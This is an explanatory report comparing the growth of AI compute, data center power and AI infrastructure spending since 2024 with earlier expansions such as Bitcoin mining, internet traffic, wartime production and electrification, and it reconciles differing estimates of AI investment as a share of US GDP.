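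Anthropic's growth is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 the company was spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute, at about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour. That would pay for about 209,000 H100-equivalents running all year. Compared with the 1.19 million in the table, this implies 5.7× growth in a year. But the later estimate is based on a different kind of evidence, an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Anthropic's reported compute spending grew only 2.7× between 2024 and 2025. Some of the apparent growth may come from the change of method, although spending could also have risen sharply late in 2025.

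No comparable data series exists for the power used by all the world's AI chips. If compute per watt grew as much worldwide in 2025 as it did at OpenAI, tripling the world's compute would have taken about 2.1 times as much power.

### Watching the data centers

Satellite images and building permits provide evidence that doesn't depend on chip prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 large American sites that held about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide by late 2025. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the project covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The dates of each site's milestones are approximate because new images and filings arrive irregularly. Epoch AI uses the earliest date by which it expects the site to have reached the milestone.

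The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's list of record holders includes Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024; an Amazon site built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 300,000 in June 2025; and Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 in May 2026. The record for power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

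Compute that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, and power that doubles every ten months grows 2.3×. Compute per watt therefore grows 1.43× a year, the same as OpenAI's improvement in 2025. The match is partly luck, since the compute and power records cover slightly different periods and don't always belong to the same site. Still, additional power accounts for most of the growth in compute in both cases.

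The size of the largest data center is a poor guide to total AI compute. In May 2026, Prometheus had less than 4% as much compute as chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and companies can set a new record by concentrating their chips in fewer places. The record can also stall while the total keeps growing. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) expects no site to be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

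Epoch AI's 2025 study covers a longer history, with more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025. It included any system with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time, and it covered an estimated 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarizes the main result. The performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year, because the number of chips in them and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year.

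Since then the largest sites have grown faster, at 3.3× a year. Some of that difference could be because the newer series measures whole data centers. The study's 1.6× for better chips isn't comparable with OpenAI's 1.3×, which measures improvement per watt. Newer chips use more power, so performance improves more per chip than per watt. A GB200 has 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, but only about 1.8 times the peak speed per watt.

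### Common mistakes with these figures

Chips start running some time after they are sold. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". A constant delay lowers the total amount of running compute without changing steady growth, but a shrinking delay makes growth look faster for a while. If the typical delay had fallen from two quarters to one at the end of 2025, running compute would have jumped by about a third without any extra sales. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but with sales growing this fast, old chips are a small part of the total.

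Some power figures cover only the chips, while others cover the whole data center. An H100 is rated at 700 watts but needs about 1,450 with its server and networking, and more with cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. The figure of over 10 GW for the world's AI chips excludes this extra power, while OpenAI's 1.9 GW includes it, so comparing the two would make OpenAI's share of the world's AI power look about twice as large as it is.

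Peak computing speed overstates what chips achieve in practice, but it can understate how fast their usefulness is growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while peak computing capacity had grown 2.6×. The agent estimate accounts for memory and for communication between chips, both of which matter a great deal for running agents.

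The hyperscalers' 71% of the world's AI compute already includes much of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so adding the developers' totals to it would count those chips twice. The two developers' totals also aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI's total for Anthropic includes the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models for their own customers, because Anthropic pays for them, but its total for OpenAI leaves out the equivalent Microsoft chips. Including those could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

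The size of training runs is the fastest-growing measure, but it is a poor substitute for installed capacity because a developer can enlarge a run without adding chips. It can run its chips for longer, use them more efficiently or take them away from other work. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 H100s could do in 29 days at peak speed or 88 days at a third of peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. Over five years, growth of 5× a year multiplies a quantity by 3,125, while 2.5× a year, the recent pace of chip sales, multiplies it by 98.

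## Comparing compute and power with the fastest earlier expansions

In 2024 Epoch AI reported that AI training compute was growing about 4× a year, faster than three earlier technologies in their fastest years: mobile phone adoption (2× a year from 1980 to 1987), solar capacity (1.5× a year from 2001 to 2010) and human genome sequencing (3.3× a year from 2008 to 2015). The comparison was a passing remark in the introduction to a study of whether training runs could keep growing until 2030, so it needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of a record.

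The periods are reasonable because seven to nine years is long enough to average out an unusual year, and Epoch AI chose the older technologies' periods of fastest growth. AI's growth has also lasted for years, with training compute for leading language models growing about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

The units are a bigger problem. The training compute figure covers only the largest individual runs, which a developer can enlarge without adding chips, while the other three figures each cover a whole technology. The equivalent for genomes would be the size of the largest single sequencing project.

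Whether AI leads depends on which measure is used. Recent AI chip sales grew 2.5× a year, slower than genome sequencing but faster than phones and solar power. The world's stock of AI compute grew about 3× a year, which is still slower than genome sequencing. AI comes first only on measures of single runs or single developers, such as OpenAI's compute, which grew 4.1× a year.

Compute also grows when chips improve, even if their number stays the same. Including this improvement seems fair in a comparison with genomes or solar power, because better sequencing machines and panels raised those totals too. But a phone subscription counts as one however good the phone is, so the comparable AI figure is the number of chips. In the leading AI supercomputers, that number grew 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2025, more slowly than phone subscriptions had grown.

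The result is similar for spending. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chip performance an inflation-adjusted dollar buys has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. If the compute sold grows 2.5× a year, spending on chips grows about 1.7× a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). This figure is approximate because the two trends start a year apart and price improvements come in jumps with each new generation of chips.

All three older technologies began their fast growth from a very small base. At the start of 2008, laboratories had sequenced the complete genomes of at most a few dozen people. The world had less than 2 GW of solar panels in 2001. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) reports 200,000 American mobile phone subscribers in June 1985 and 890,000 in June 1987, a growth rate of 2.1× a year. Growth averaged only 1.4× a year during the 1990s, yet the industry gained 21 million subscribers in the year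 to June 2000, thirty times as many as in those two early years combined.

AI chip sales were much further along when the 2.5× trend began. Chipmakers sold about 930,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024, and Nvidia alone took in $102 billion from AI chips and servers over the following year. The base effect therefore explains less of AI's current growth than of the growth of the three older technologies.

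### Computing's own past

Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip was doubling every year. He later slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years (1.4× a year), according to *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, or every 18 months (1.6× a year), according to Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. AI compute is growing faster than any of these rates, but this is weak evidence of anything unusual. Moore's law describes how much fits on a chip, so almost any chip industry that sells more chips each year will outpace it.

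Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated the cost of a standard amount of computation on 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to the personal computers of 2006. He found that the cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and 64% a year after that. A logarithmic rate of *r* corresponds to a growth factor of e^r, so the amount of computation a dollar could buy grew each year by a factor of e^0.37, or 1.45, in the first period and e^0.64, or 1.9, in the second.

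AI chips' performance per dollar is improving by 1.49× a year, about the pace of the mainframe era and slower than computers managed in the 1980s and 1990s. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) likewise found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. The comparison with earlier eras is rough, since Nordhaus measured performance on standard tasks and Epoch AI uses peak speed. But if AI compute is growing at an unprecedented rate, improvements in performance per dollar don't explain it.

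*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) gives the best historical estimate of the world's total computing capacity. It adds up the installed capacity of personal computers, servers, supercomputers, phones, game consoles, pocket calculators, graphics chips and the small processors inside appliances. The total rose from 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 to 196 quintillion (1.96 × 10²⁰) in 2007, a 268,000-fold increase, or 1.8× a year. Growth sped up from 1.6× a year between 1986 and 1993 to nearly 2× a year between 2000 and 2007.

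AI compute tripled in 2025, which is clearly faster than that. The comparison calls for caution because AI chips are only one part of the world's computing, and the fastest-growing part of anything grows faster than the whole. Hilbert and López found the same pattern in the period they studied, when specialized processors grew 86% a year and general-purpose computers grew 61%. By 2007, general-purpose computers made up just 3% of the total. AI's growth has also lasted for a much shorter time. Even at 3× a year, AI compute would need more than 11 years to multiply 268,000-fold.

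AI started from a much larger amount of computing, though. The 100,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1 can perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at peak, nominally the same as all the world's computers in 2007. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because an 8-bit operation on an AI chip does less than a typical computer instruction.

The older growth also came more from cheaper computation. Between 1986 and 2007, the world's computing capacity grew 1.8× a year while, on Nordhaus's figures, the amount of computation a dollar bought grew about 1.9× a year. Cheaper computation alone could therefore account for all the growth. This probably overstates its role, since the typical device improved more slowly than the ones Nordhaus studied and the world did spend more on computers. For AI chips, on a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for only about 44% of the growth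 in compute sold since 2024, and extra spending accounts for the other 56%.

The world's fastest supercomputer performed 59.7 billion operations per second in June 1993 and 280,600 billion in November 2006, according to Nordhaus, an increase of 1.9× a year. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025. However, some of the long-term growth in AI compute comes from less precise arithmetic. An H100 is rated at twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles its rated compute without buying new hardware.

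AI training compute grew faster in the 2010s than it does now. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. Before 2012 it had doubled roughly every two years, in line with Moore's law. The fast phase started with AlexNet, an image-recognition model trained on two graphics cards in less than a week. Most of the notable results over the next two years used no more than eight such chips, so researchers could multiply their compute quickly by using more chips at once. The largest runs in 2018 still used hardware worth only a few million dollars. Compute now grows 5× a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5× a year, from a far higher level.

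### Bitcoin and the early internet

Bitcoin's computing rate grew much faster than AI compute has. Computers on the Bitcoin network compete for new coins by repeatedly performing a calculation called a hash, so the number of hashes per second measures the computing power committed to the network. The blogger mrb put the rate in early 2010 at about 10 million hashes per second. By January 2013 it had reached 25 trillion, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Bitcoin Arms Race Is On*, a 2.5-million-fold increase in three years, or about 136× a year. By June 2013 it was 148.5 trillion, about six times the January figure, according to CoinDesk's *Exponential leap in Bitcoin hash rates*.

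In early 2010, a handful of desktop computers could have supplied the Bitcoin network's entire computing power. Miners then moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards, and much of the early growth came from people switching existing hardware to mining. From 2013 they bought chips that could only compute hashes. Mining eventually moved from homemade machines to data centers full of these chips (Taylor, 2017). Each change in hardware brought a huge one-time gain in speed, as the switch to Blackwell chips did on a smaller scale for AI developers. The hash rate is also a poor measure of general computing power, since a Bitcoin chip can't train a model.

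Internet traffic is a better test, because millions of people wanted the internet for many different purposes. Coffman and Odlyzko of AT&T estimated how much data crossed the main American networks each December. Traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes a month in 1994 to about 1,500 in 1996, or 9.6× a year. The 1994 figure leaves out a small amount of traffic on other networks, so the true growth was slightly lower. But traffic started from a small base, since 16.3 terabytes a month averages about 49 megabits per second, which one modern home connection can exceed.

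After 1996, when the internet was larger, its traffic grew more slowly than AI compute is growing now. Traffic grew between 1.9× and 2.2× a year from 1996, reaching 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month by December 2000. It had also roughly doubled each year between 1990 and 1994. Averaged over the decade, traffic grew about 2.7× or 2.8× a year, slightly faster than AI chip sales are growing, but only because of two exceptional years in the middle.

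Through the late 1990s, people in the industry kept believing that traffic was doubling every three or four months, as it had in those two years, although the evidence against it was easy to find. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, by the end of 2000 each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 megabits per second around the clock. Telecoms companies had built for that kind of demand, and the crash came when investors noticed that actual demand fell short. AI's sixfold growth in 2023 could mislead people in the same way if they keep quoting it as the trend.

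### Emergencies

American aircraft production in the Second World War is the strongest rival to AI's growth rate, because aircraft manufacturing was already an industry when its rapid growth began. By the commonly quoted totals, factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 86,000 in 1943. Output therefore grew 2.4× a year for three years, almost the same as the 2.5× for AI chip sales. Aircraft production probably grew faster in units alone, because the chip figure is in H100-equivalents, which include improvements in the chips, while the aircraft count leaves out improvements in the aircraft.

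They did it under conditions no AI company has. The government was the only major customer, it paid for many of the plants, and it stopped carmakers from making cars.

Penicillin production, an emergency effort that started from near zero, grew far faster in the same war. American output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.7 trillion in 1944 and 6.8 trillion in 1945. That averages 18× a year, but output rose about 80-fold in the first year and fourfold in the second.

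Covid-19 vaccines were an even more extreme case of both. Health workers had given roughly 10 million doses by the end of 2020 and about 9 billion a year later. The increase was 900-fold mainly because regulators approved the first vaccines in December 2020. In 2022, health workers gave fewer than half as many doses as in 2021, because most people who wanted a vaccine already had one.

### Electric power

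Growth in compute partly reflects better chips, whereas a gigawatt is the same amount of power in 2026 as it was in 1926. Measuring the buildout in power also allows a direct comparison with electrification.

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. If that figure grew about 2.1× in 2025, as OpenAI's efficiency gains suggest, it rose by about 16 GW during the year, from about 14 GW to 30 GW.

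Satellite counts of the largest sites are roughly consistent with this. Epoch AI's data center project now covers 99 sites totaling 20.4 GW. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites, whose estimated capacity rose tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That rate, 3.2× a year, overstates how fast AI's total power is growing because the tracked sites are ones that are large or under construction now. Two years earlier, they averaged about 20 MW each.

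Electricity use has grown more slowly than capacity. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while data centers of all kinds used 17% more. Chips that arrive in December add to year-end capacity but use almost no electricity that year, which could explain part of the difference. For comparison, electricity demand from electric vehicles rose 38% in 2025, according to IEA figures reported in Income Magazine's *AIE* (2026).

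AI's 16 GW is small next to what whole countries have built. American power companies added about 58 GW of generating capacity in 2002, during a rush to build gas-fired plants. China added about 430 GW in 2024, or 16 GW roughly every two weeks. Even battery storage, a young technology, grew by about 110 GW worldwide in 2025.

Gigawatts of generating capacity and gigawatts of demand aren't quite equivalent. Most of what China added was solar and wind, which produce well below their rated capacity on average, while Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of theirs. Comparing electricity use avoids this problem, but AI's growth still looks small. All the world's data centers used about 70 terawatt-hours (TWh) more in 2025 than in 2024, an average of 8 GW. World electricity demand grew 3%, or more than 800 TWh. The IEA had forecast that China would account for over half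 of that year's growth, according to Semafor's *US data centers to drive electricity demand to record levels* (2025).

AI's effect on electricity demand should be most visible in the United States. American electricity demand rose 2.1% in 2025, about double the average of the previous decade, and data centers accounted for roughly half of the increase, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* (2026). American power stations produce about 477 GW on average, so data centers' share of the increase was about 5 GW.

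In the 1960s, American electricity generation grew from about 760 TWh to 1,535 TWh, or 7.3% a year. That added an average of 9 GW each year, nearly twice what data centers added in 2025, to a system less than half today's size. The gap is much wider as a share of the existing system, at 7.3% a year for the whole postwar boom and about 1% for data centers. One percent is still a lot for a single kind of customer. It slightly exceeds the peak growth of onshore wind in the typical country, which Cherp and colleagues put at 0.8% of electricity supply a year.

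Forecasts don't clearly point to a record either. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The country hasn't had growth like that since the 1980s, which implies that it had similar growth then or earlier.

AI data centers may set a record for power use at a single site. In 2024, Epoch AI noted that the largest industrial users of electricity, such as aluminum smelters, need at most about a gigawatt, and that a site using several gigawatts would be unprecedented. As of November 2026, the largest AI data centers were still approaching a gigawatt.

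### Which claim survives

The table lists the expansions in order of growth factor. Figures for the wartime, vaccine, solar and national power cases are rounded totals, and AI's power and stock figures are approximate.

| Expansion | Period | Growth factor a year | Starting size | Absolute addition | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine doses given, cumulative | End of 2020 to end of 2021 | 900× | 10 million | 9 billion | Emergency, near-zero start |
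| Bitcoin hashes per second | Early 2010 to January 2013 | 136× | 10 million | 25 trillion | Near-zero start; purpose-built chips only at the end |
| US penicillin output | 1943–1945 | 18× | 21 billion units a year | 6.8 trillion units a year | Emergency, near-zero start |
| AI training runs, early phase | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 5 × 10¹⁷ operations | 1.5 × 10²³ operations | Near-zero start |
| US internet traffic | 1994–1996 | 9.6× | 16 terabytes a month | 1,480 terabytes a month | Near-zero start |
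| Largest known AI training run (GPT-4 to Grok 4) | 2023–2025 | 4× | 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations | Purpose-built chips |
| Human genomes sequenced | 2008–2015 | 3.3× | A few dozen at most | About 4,300 times the starting figure | Near-zero start |
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | 3× | 7 million H100-equivalents | 13 million H100-equivalents | Purpose-built chips |
| AI compute sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.9 million H100-equivalents | About 3 million H100-equivalents by late 2025 | Purpose-built chips |
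| US military aircraft output | 1940–1943 | 2.4× | 6,000 a year | 80,000 a year | Emergency |
| US mobile phone subscribers | 1985–1987 | 2.1× | 200,000 | 690,000 | Near-zero start |
| Power needed by the world's AI chips | 2025 | 2.1× | 14 GW | 16 GW | |
| US internet traffic | 1996–2000 | 1.9–2.2× | 1,500 terabytes a month | 18,500–33,500 terabytes a month | |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2006 | 1.9× | 60 billion operations per second | 281 trillion operations per second | |
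| World computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 1.8× | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second | 2 × 10²⁰ instructions per second | |
| World solar capacity | 2001–2010 | 1.5× | Under 2 GW | Almost 40 GW | Small start |
| China's generating capacity | 2024 | 1.15× | 2,900 GW | 430 GW | |
| US electricity generation | 1960–1970 | 1.07× | 760 TWh a year | 775 TWh a year | |
| US generating capacity | 2002 | 1.07× | 850 GW | 58 GW | |

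Vaccines, Bitcoin, penicillin, early internet traffic and genome sequencing all grew faster than AI chip sales are growing now, so the growth of AI compute is not the fastest ever. But each was an emergency effort, started from almost nothing, or both. None of the peacetime expansions in the table that were already large grew as fast as 2.5× a year.

AI is "already large" by any reasonable definition of that phrase. American internet revenue was still under $25 billion in 2000, after the traffic boom, and Nvidia's sales of AI chips and servers were four times that in the first year of the 2.5× trend. Adjusting for inflation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. These comparisons support the claim that AI compute is growing faster than any earlier peacetime expansion of comparable size on this list, and about as fast as wartime aircraft production. AI's growth factor for electric power is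 also high, but countries have repeatedly added far more gigawatts in a year than AI has.

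## Measuring what is being spent on AI infrastructure

Canals and railways used no chips and almost no electricity, so comparing the AI buildout with them means comparing spending. Analysts measure spending on AI infrastructure by adding up companies' capital expenditure, by looking for the rise in investment in a country's national accounts, or by adding up the planned capacity of data centers and multiplying it by a cost per gigawatt. Their estimates for the United States in 2026 range from under 1% of GDP to about 4%.

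### Company accounts

Capital expenditure is the easiest measure to find, because public companies report it every quarter. Wachter and Wachter collected the five hyperscalers' figures for 2022–2025. The last column of the table gives the companies' latest targets for 2026. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) compiles these for every company except Oracle, whose target comes from AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) and covers the year to May 2027.

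| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 92.5 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 813–833 |

Total spending didn't rise in the year after ChatGPT's release, then grew 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 total at $755 billion, but the latest targets exceed $800 billion, as does Van Nieuwerburgh's projection.

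Van Nieuwerburgh puts the 2025 total at more than $400 billion, compared with $381 billion in the table. Accounting years probably explain most of the difference. The table's 2025 figures for Microsoft and Oracle stop in June and May of that year, so they miss several months when spending was rising quickly. The apparent doubling from 2025 to 2026 is therefore somewhat exaggerated.

Comparing the same quarter in two years avoids the problem. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier by Fitzgerald's calculation. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites Financial Times figures that show an 83% increase, from $113 billion to $207 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports that Amazon alone spent $77.3 billion, about $20 billion more than analysts had expected.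 Spending is therefore growing faster than it did in 2025, from a much larger base.

The four companies have already spent over $515 billion in 2026. To meet their targets of $720–740 billion, they need to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third.

Forecasts of this spending have usually been too low. The investment bank Goldman Sachs found that analysts began both 2024 and 2025 expecting growth of roughly 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. In 2026 the four companies' targets rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. They fell slightly in October, when Microsoft cut its target by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

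Capital expenditure also includes spending unrelated to AI. Wachter and Wachter note that the $155 billion spent in 2022 paid for Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, offices and ordinary cloud computing, as well as whatever AI equipment the companies were buying before the boom.

Leases make the companies' spending figures hard to compare. Microsoft's 2026 figure includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Meta adds only the repayments it makes on such leases, while Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report the cash they spend on property and equipment. Some leases don't appear in any of these totals yet because they haven't started. By March 2026 Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of these, up from $92.7 billion nine months earlier. Oracle's figure also leaves out chips that customers supply for use in its data centers.

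Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four specialist cloud companies (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) spent $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, on top of what the five hyperscalers spent. Adding these amounts to the hyperscalers' total doesn't count anything twice, because a hyperscaler that rents computing power from CoreWeave records the payments as operating costs. Leaving these companies out matters more in 2026, because SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centers, planned to invest $88.1 billion during the year, according to Finance.ua. That is almost as much as Oracle's target, although some of it presumably goes to rockets and satellites.

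### National accounts

The national accounts are a government's statistics on everything the economy produces, buys and invests. Unlike company reports, they cover companies of every size and count only what those companies install inside the country. But they don't list AI separately. Soto and colleagues, quoted in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), call this one of the main obstacles to measuring AI's effect on growth.

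Epoch AI gets around the problem by combining three parts:

1. **Computers.** It takes official figures for private investment in computers and related equipment and divides them by GDP. It fits a trend to this share for 2015–2022, extends the trend to the present, and attributes any spending above it to AI.
2. **Buildings.** It adds all spending on data center construction, which the Census Bureau surveys every month.
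3. **Networking.** The official category for communications equipment mixes data center switches with telecoms and office equipment, so Epoch AI makes its own estimate. It starts with the revenue of Arista, a company that had 19% of the world market for data center Ethernet switches in late 2025. This implies a market of about $36 billion a year, and Epoch AI assigns 70% of that, or $25 billion, to the United States. It then adds Nvidia's sales of InfiniBand switches, the main alternative to Ethernet.

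As a formula, the estimate is

AI share of GDP = (C ÷ Y − trend share) + D ÷ Y + N ÷ Y

where C is investment in computers, D is data center construction, N is networking and Y is GDP. For the first quarter of 2026 the result was about 0.8%, according to Epoch AI's Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*. All computing infrastructure, including the part that follows the old trend, came to 1.5% of GDP, compared with an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022.

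The trend represents what companies would have spent on computers without the AI boom, which nobody can observe. The estimate is too low if companies are putting off buying ordinary servers and laptops to pay for AI chips, and too high if their ordinary spending has grown faster than the old trend. An error of 0.1% of GDP in the trend changes the estimate by about an eighth. The trend also includes any AI chips that companies would have bought at their pre-2023 pace, so the method measures only the spending added by the boom, not all AI investment.

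Epoch AI has some evidence that the trend is reasonable. Since mid-2023, growth in computer investment has closely followed both American imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers, as one would expect if AI had caused most of the rise. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* used a 2011–2022 trend and got only 0.2–0.3% of GDP for the second quarter of 2025. But spending grew so much over the next nine months that this figure is little help in judging how much the choice of trend matters.

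The official data may also miss some of the investment. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists believe business investment statistics undercount semiconductors. Apricitas likewise reports that the statistics have trouble with computer parts. When a hyperscaler buys chips separately and has another company build servers around them, the purchase may look like one of parts, which statisticians don't normally count as investment.

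Epoch AI's figures are in current dollars, so they mix changes in quantity with changes in price. Epoch AI expects growth in computers to be faster after adjusting for inflation than in dollars, because the machines keep improving. That was a safe assumption for most of computing's history, but Apricitas found in February 2026 that computer prices were rising at the second-fastest pace on record and that memory prices had more than tripled in a year. Some of the recent growth in spending therefore bought no additional computing power.

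### Counting projects

An analyst can also estimate spending by adding up the power capacity of planned data centers, multiplying by a cost per gigawatt, and spreading the result over the years of construction. Van Nieuwerburgh does this for the United States, using the $41 billion per gigawatt that he calculated for a 200 MW campus.

He estimates that companies will complete 183 GW by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at that price. His full projection of $10.3 trillion also includes money spent by then on sites that will open later.

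This method counts a data center regardless of who owns it, so private companies and leases distort its estimates less than they distort totals from company accounts. Its weakness is timing, because companies install the computing equipment, which is most of the cost, near the end of construction. A delay of a few months can therefore push most of the spending into the next year. The method also applies one price to sites that will use different chips bought years apart.

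These weaknesses matter a great deal for a single year. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the United States is putting nearly $1.3 trillion into AI infrastructure in 2026, according to ERR's *WSJ*, an Estonian summary of a Wall Street Journal story. That would pay for about 32 GW of his campuses, about twice the 16 GW or so needed by all the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025. The total is also over 50% more than the five hyperscalers plan to spend worldwide on everything. It is possible, because builders pay for a site before it opens and other companies are also spending heavily, but it is probably closer to what the planned projects would require than to what companies are actually spending.

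### Why the estimates differ

The simplest way to express AI investment as a share of GDP is to divide all hyperscaler spending by US GDP. For 2026, Wachter and Wachter divide $755 billion by $31.5 trillion and get 2.4%. They warn that this figure is approximate because it compares worldwide spending with US GDP.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tries to correct for this and several other problems, and arrives at $581 billion, or 1.8% of US GDP. The bank doesn't publish each step, but a rough reconstruction shows how the corrections work:

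| Step | Billions of dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All hyperscaler spending that analysts expected in 2026 | 794 | 2.5% |
| Subtract the 2022 level ($155 billion) as unrelated to AI | 639 | 2.0% |
| Keep only the 70% that Epoch AI's networking estimate assigns to the United States | 447 | 1.4% |
| Add other companies building in the United States (the amount needed to reach Goldman Sachs' total) | 581 | 1.8% |

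The corrections partly cancel out. Leaving out smaller builders makes the simple calculation too low by about $134 billion, while including foreign and non-AI spending makes it too high by about $347 billion. Correcting only one of these errors could leave the result further from Goldman Sachs' estimate than correcting neither.

Leases can distort the total in either direction. If a hyperscaler and the company it leases from both report the cost of the same servers, the servers are counted twice. If the hyperscaler records only rent and the owner is a private company outside the sample, the servers are missing from the total. Goldman Sachs excludes finance leases where it can, but acknowledges that some double counting may remain.

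It also concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, including that nearly all growth in hyperscaler spending since 2022 went to AI. It therefore checks the result in two other ways, once from the profits of companies that supply the buildout and once from official investment and trade data. Both checks give just under $600 billion for the United States.

Other analysts use different definitions. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports the research firm TS Lombard's estimate of about 2% of U.S. GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), gives two figures from the national accounts, one for all spending on computers, communications equipment and data centers and another for the part of that spending above its 2015–2022 trend.

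| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Billions of dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | Above-trend computers, data center construction and networking | First quarter of 2026 | About 250 | 0.8% |
| Furman, above trend | Above-trend computers, communications equipment and data center construction | Third quarter of 2026 | About 440 | 1.3% |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment located in the United States | 2026 forecast | 581 | 1.8% |
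| TS Lombard, from Roeloffs | AI and data center infrastructure in the United States | 2026 forecast | Over 640 | About 2% |
| Wachter and Wachter | All capital expenditure of five hyperscalers, worldwide | 2026 forecast | 755 | 2.4% |
| Furman, total | All computers, communications equipment and data centers | Latest data in November 2026 | 840 | 2.5% |
| Goldman Sachs, from Reuters | AI-related hardware and intellectual property | Forecast rate at the end of 2026 | Over 900 | About 2.7% |
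| Apricitas | Computers, data centers and all software | Late 2025 | Over 1,000 | 3.5% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, from ERR | AI infrastructure in the United States | 2026 | Nearly 1,300 | About 4% |

Timing explains much of the gap at the top of the table. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four largest hyperscalers spent about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $210 billion in the third, an increase of nearly 60%. If US AI investment grew that fast, Juniewicz's 0.8% would have risen to about 1.2% by the third quarter, close to Furman's 1.3%.

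Subtracting a trend cuts Furman's estimate roughly in half, from 2.5% to 1.3%. Neither figure is wrong, since the 2.5% includes office laptops and telecoms equipment that companies would have bought anyway, while the 1.3% is an estimate of what the boom added.

The Apricitas figure is high because it includes over $750 billion of software investment. A growing share of that investment involves AI, but much of it does not. Apricitas appears to base its claim that AI is already one of the largest investments in American history on this total. Computers and data centers alone come to about $312 billion, or 1% of GDP.

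Goldman Sachs' 1.8% is the best available estimate for all of 2026 because it covers only AI in the United States, includes builders of every size, and passed two checks. It is still partly a forecast, made in August before the hyperscalers reported their record third quarter. Furman's above-trend figure is more reliable for money already spent, though it may be too low if official statistics undercount chips.

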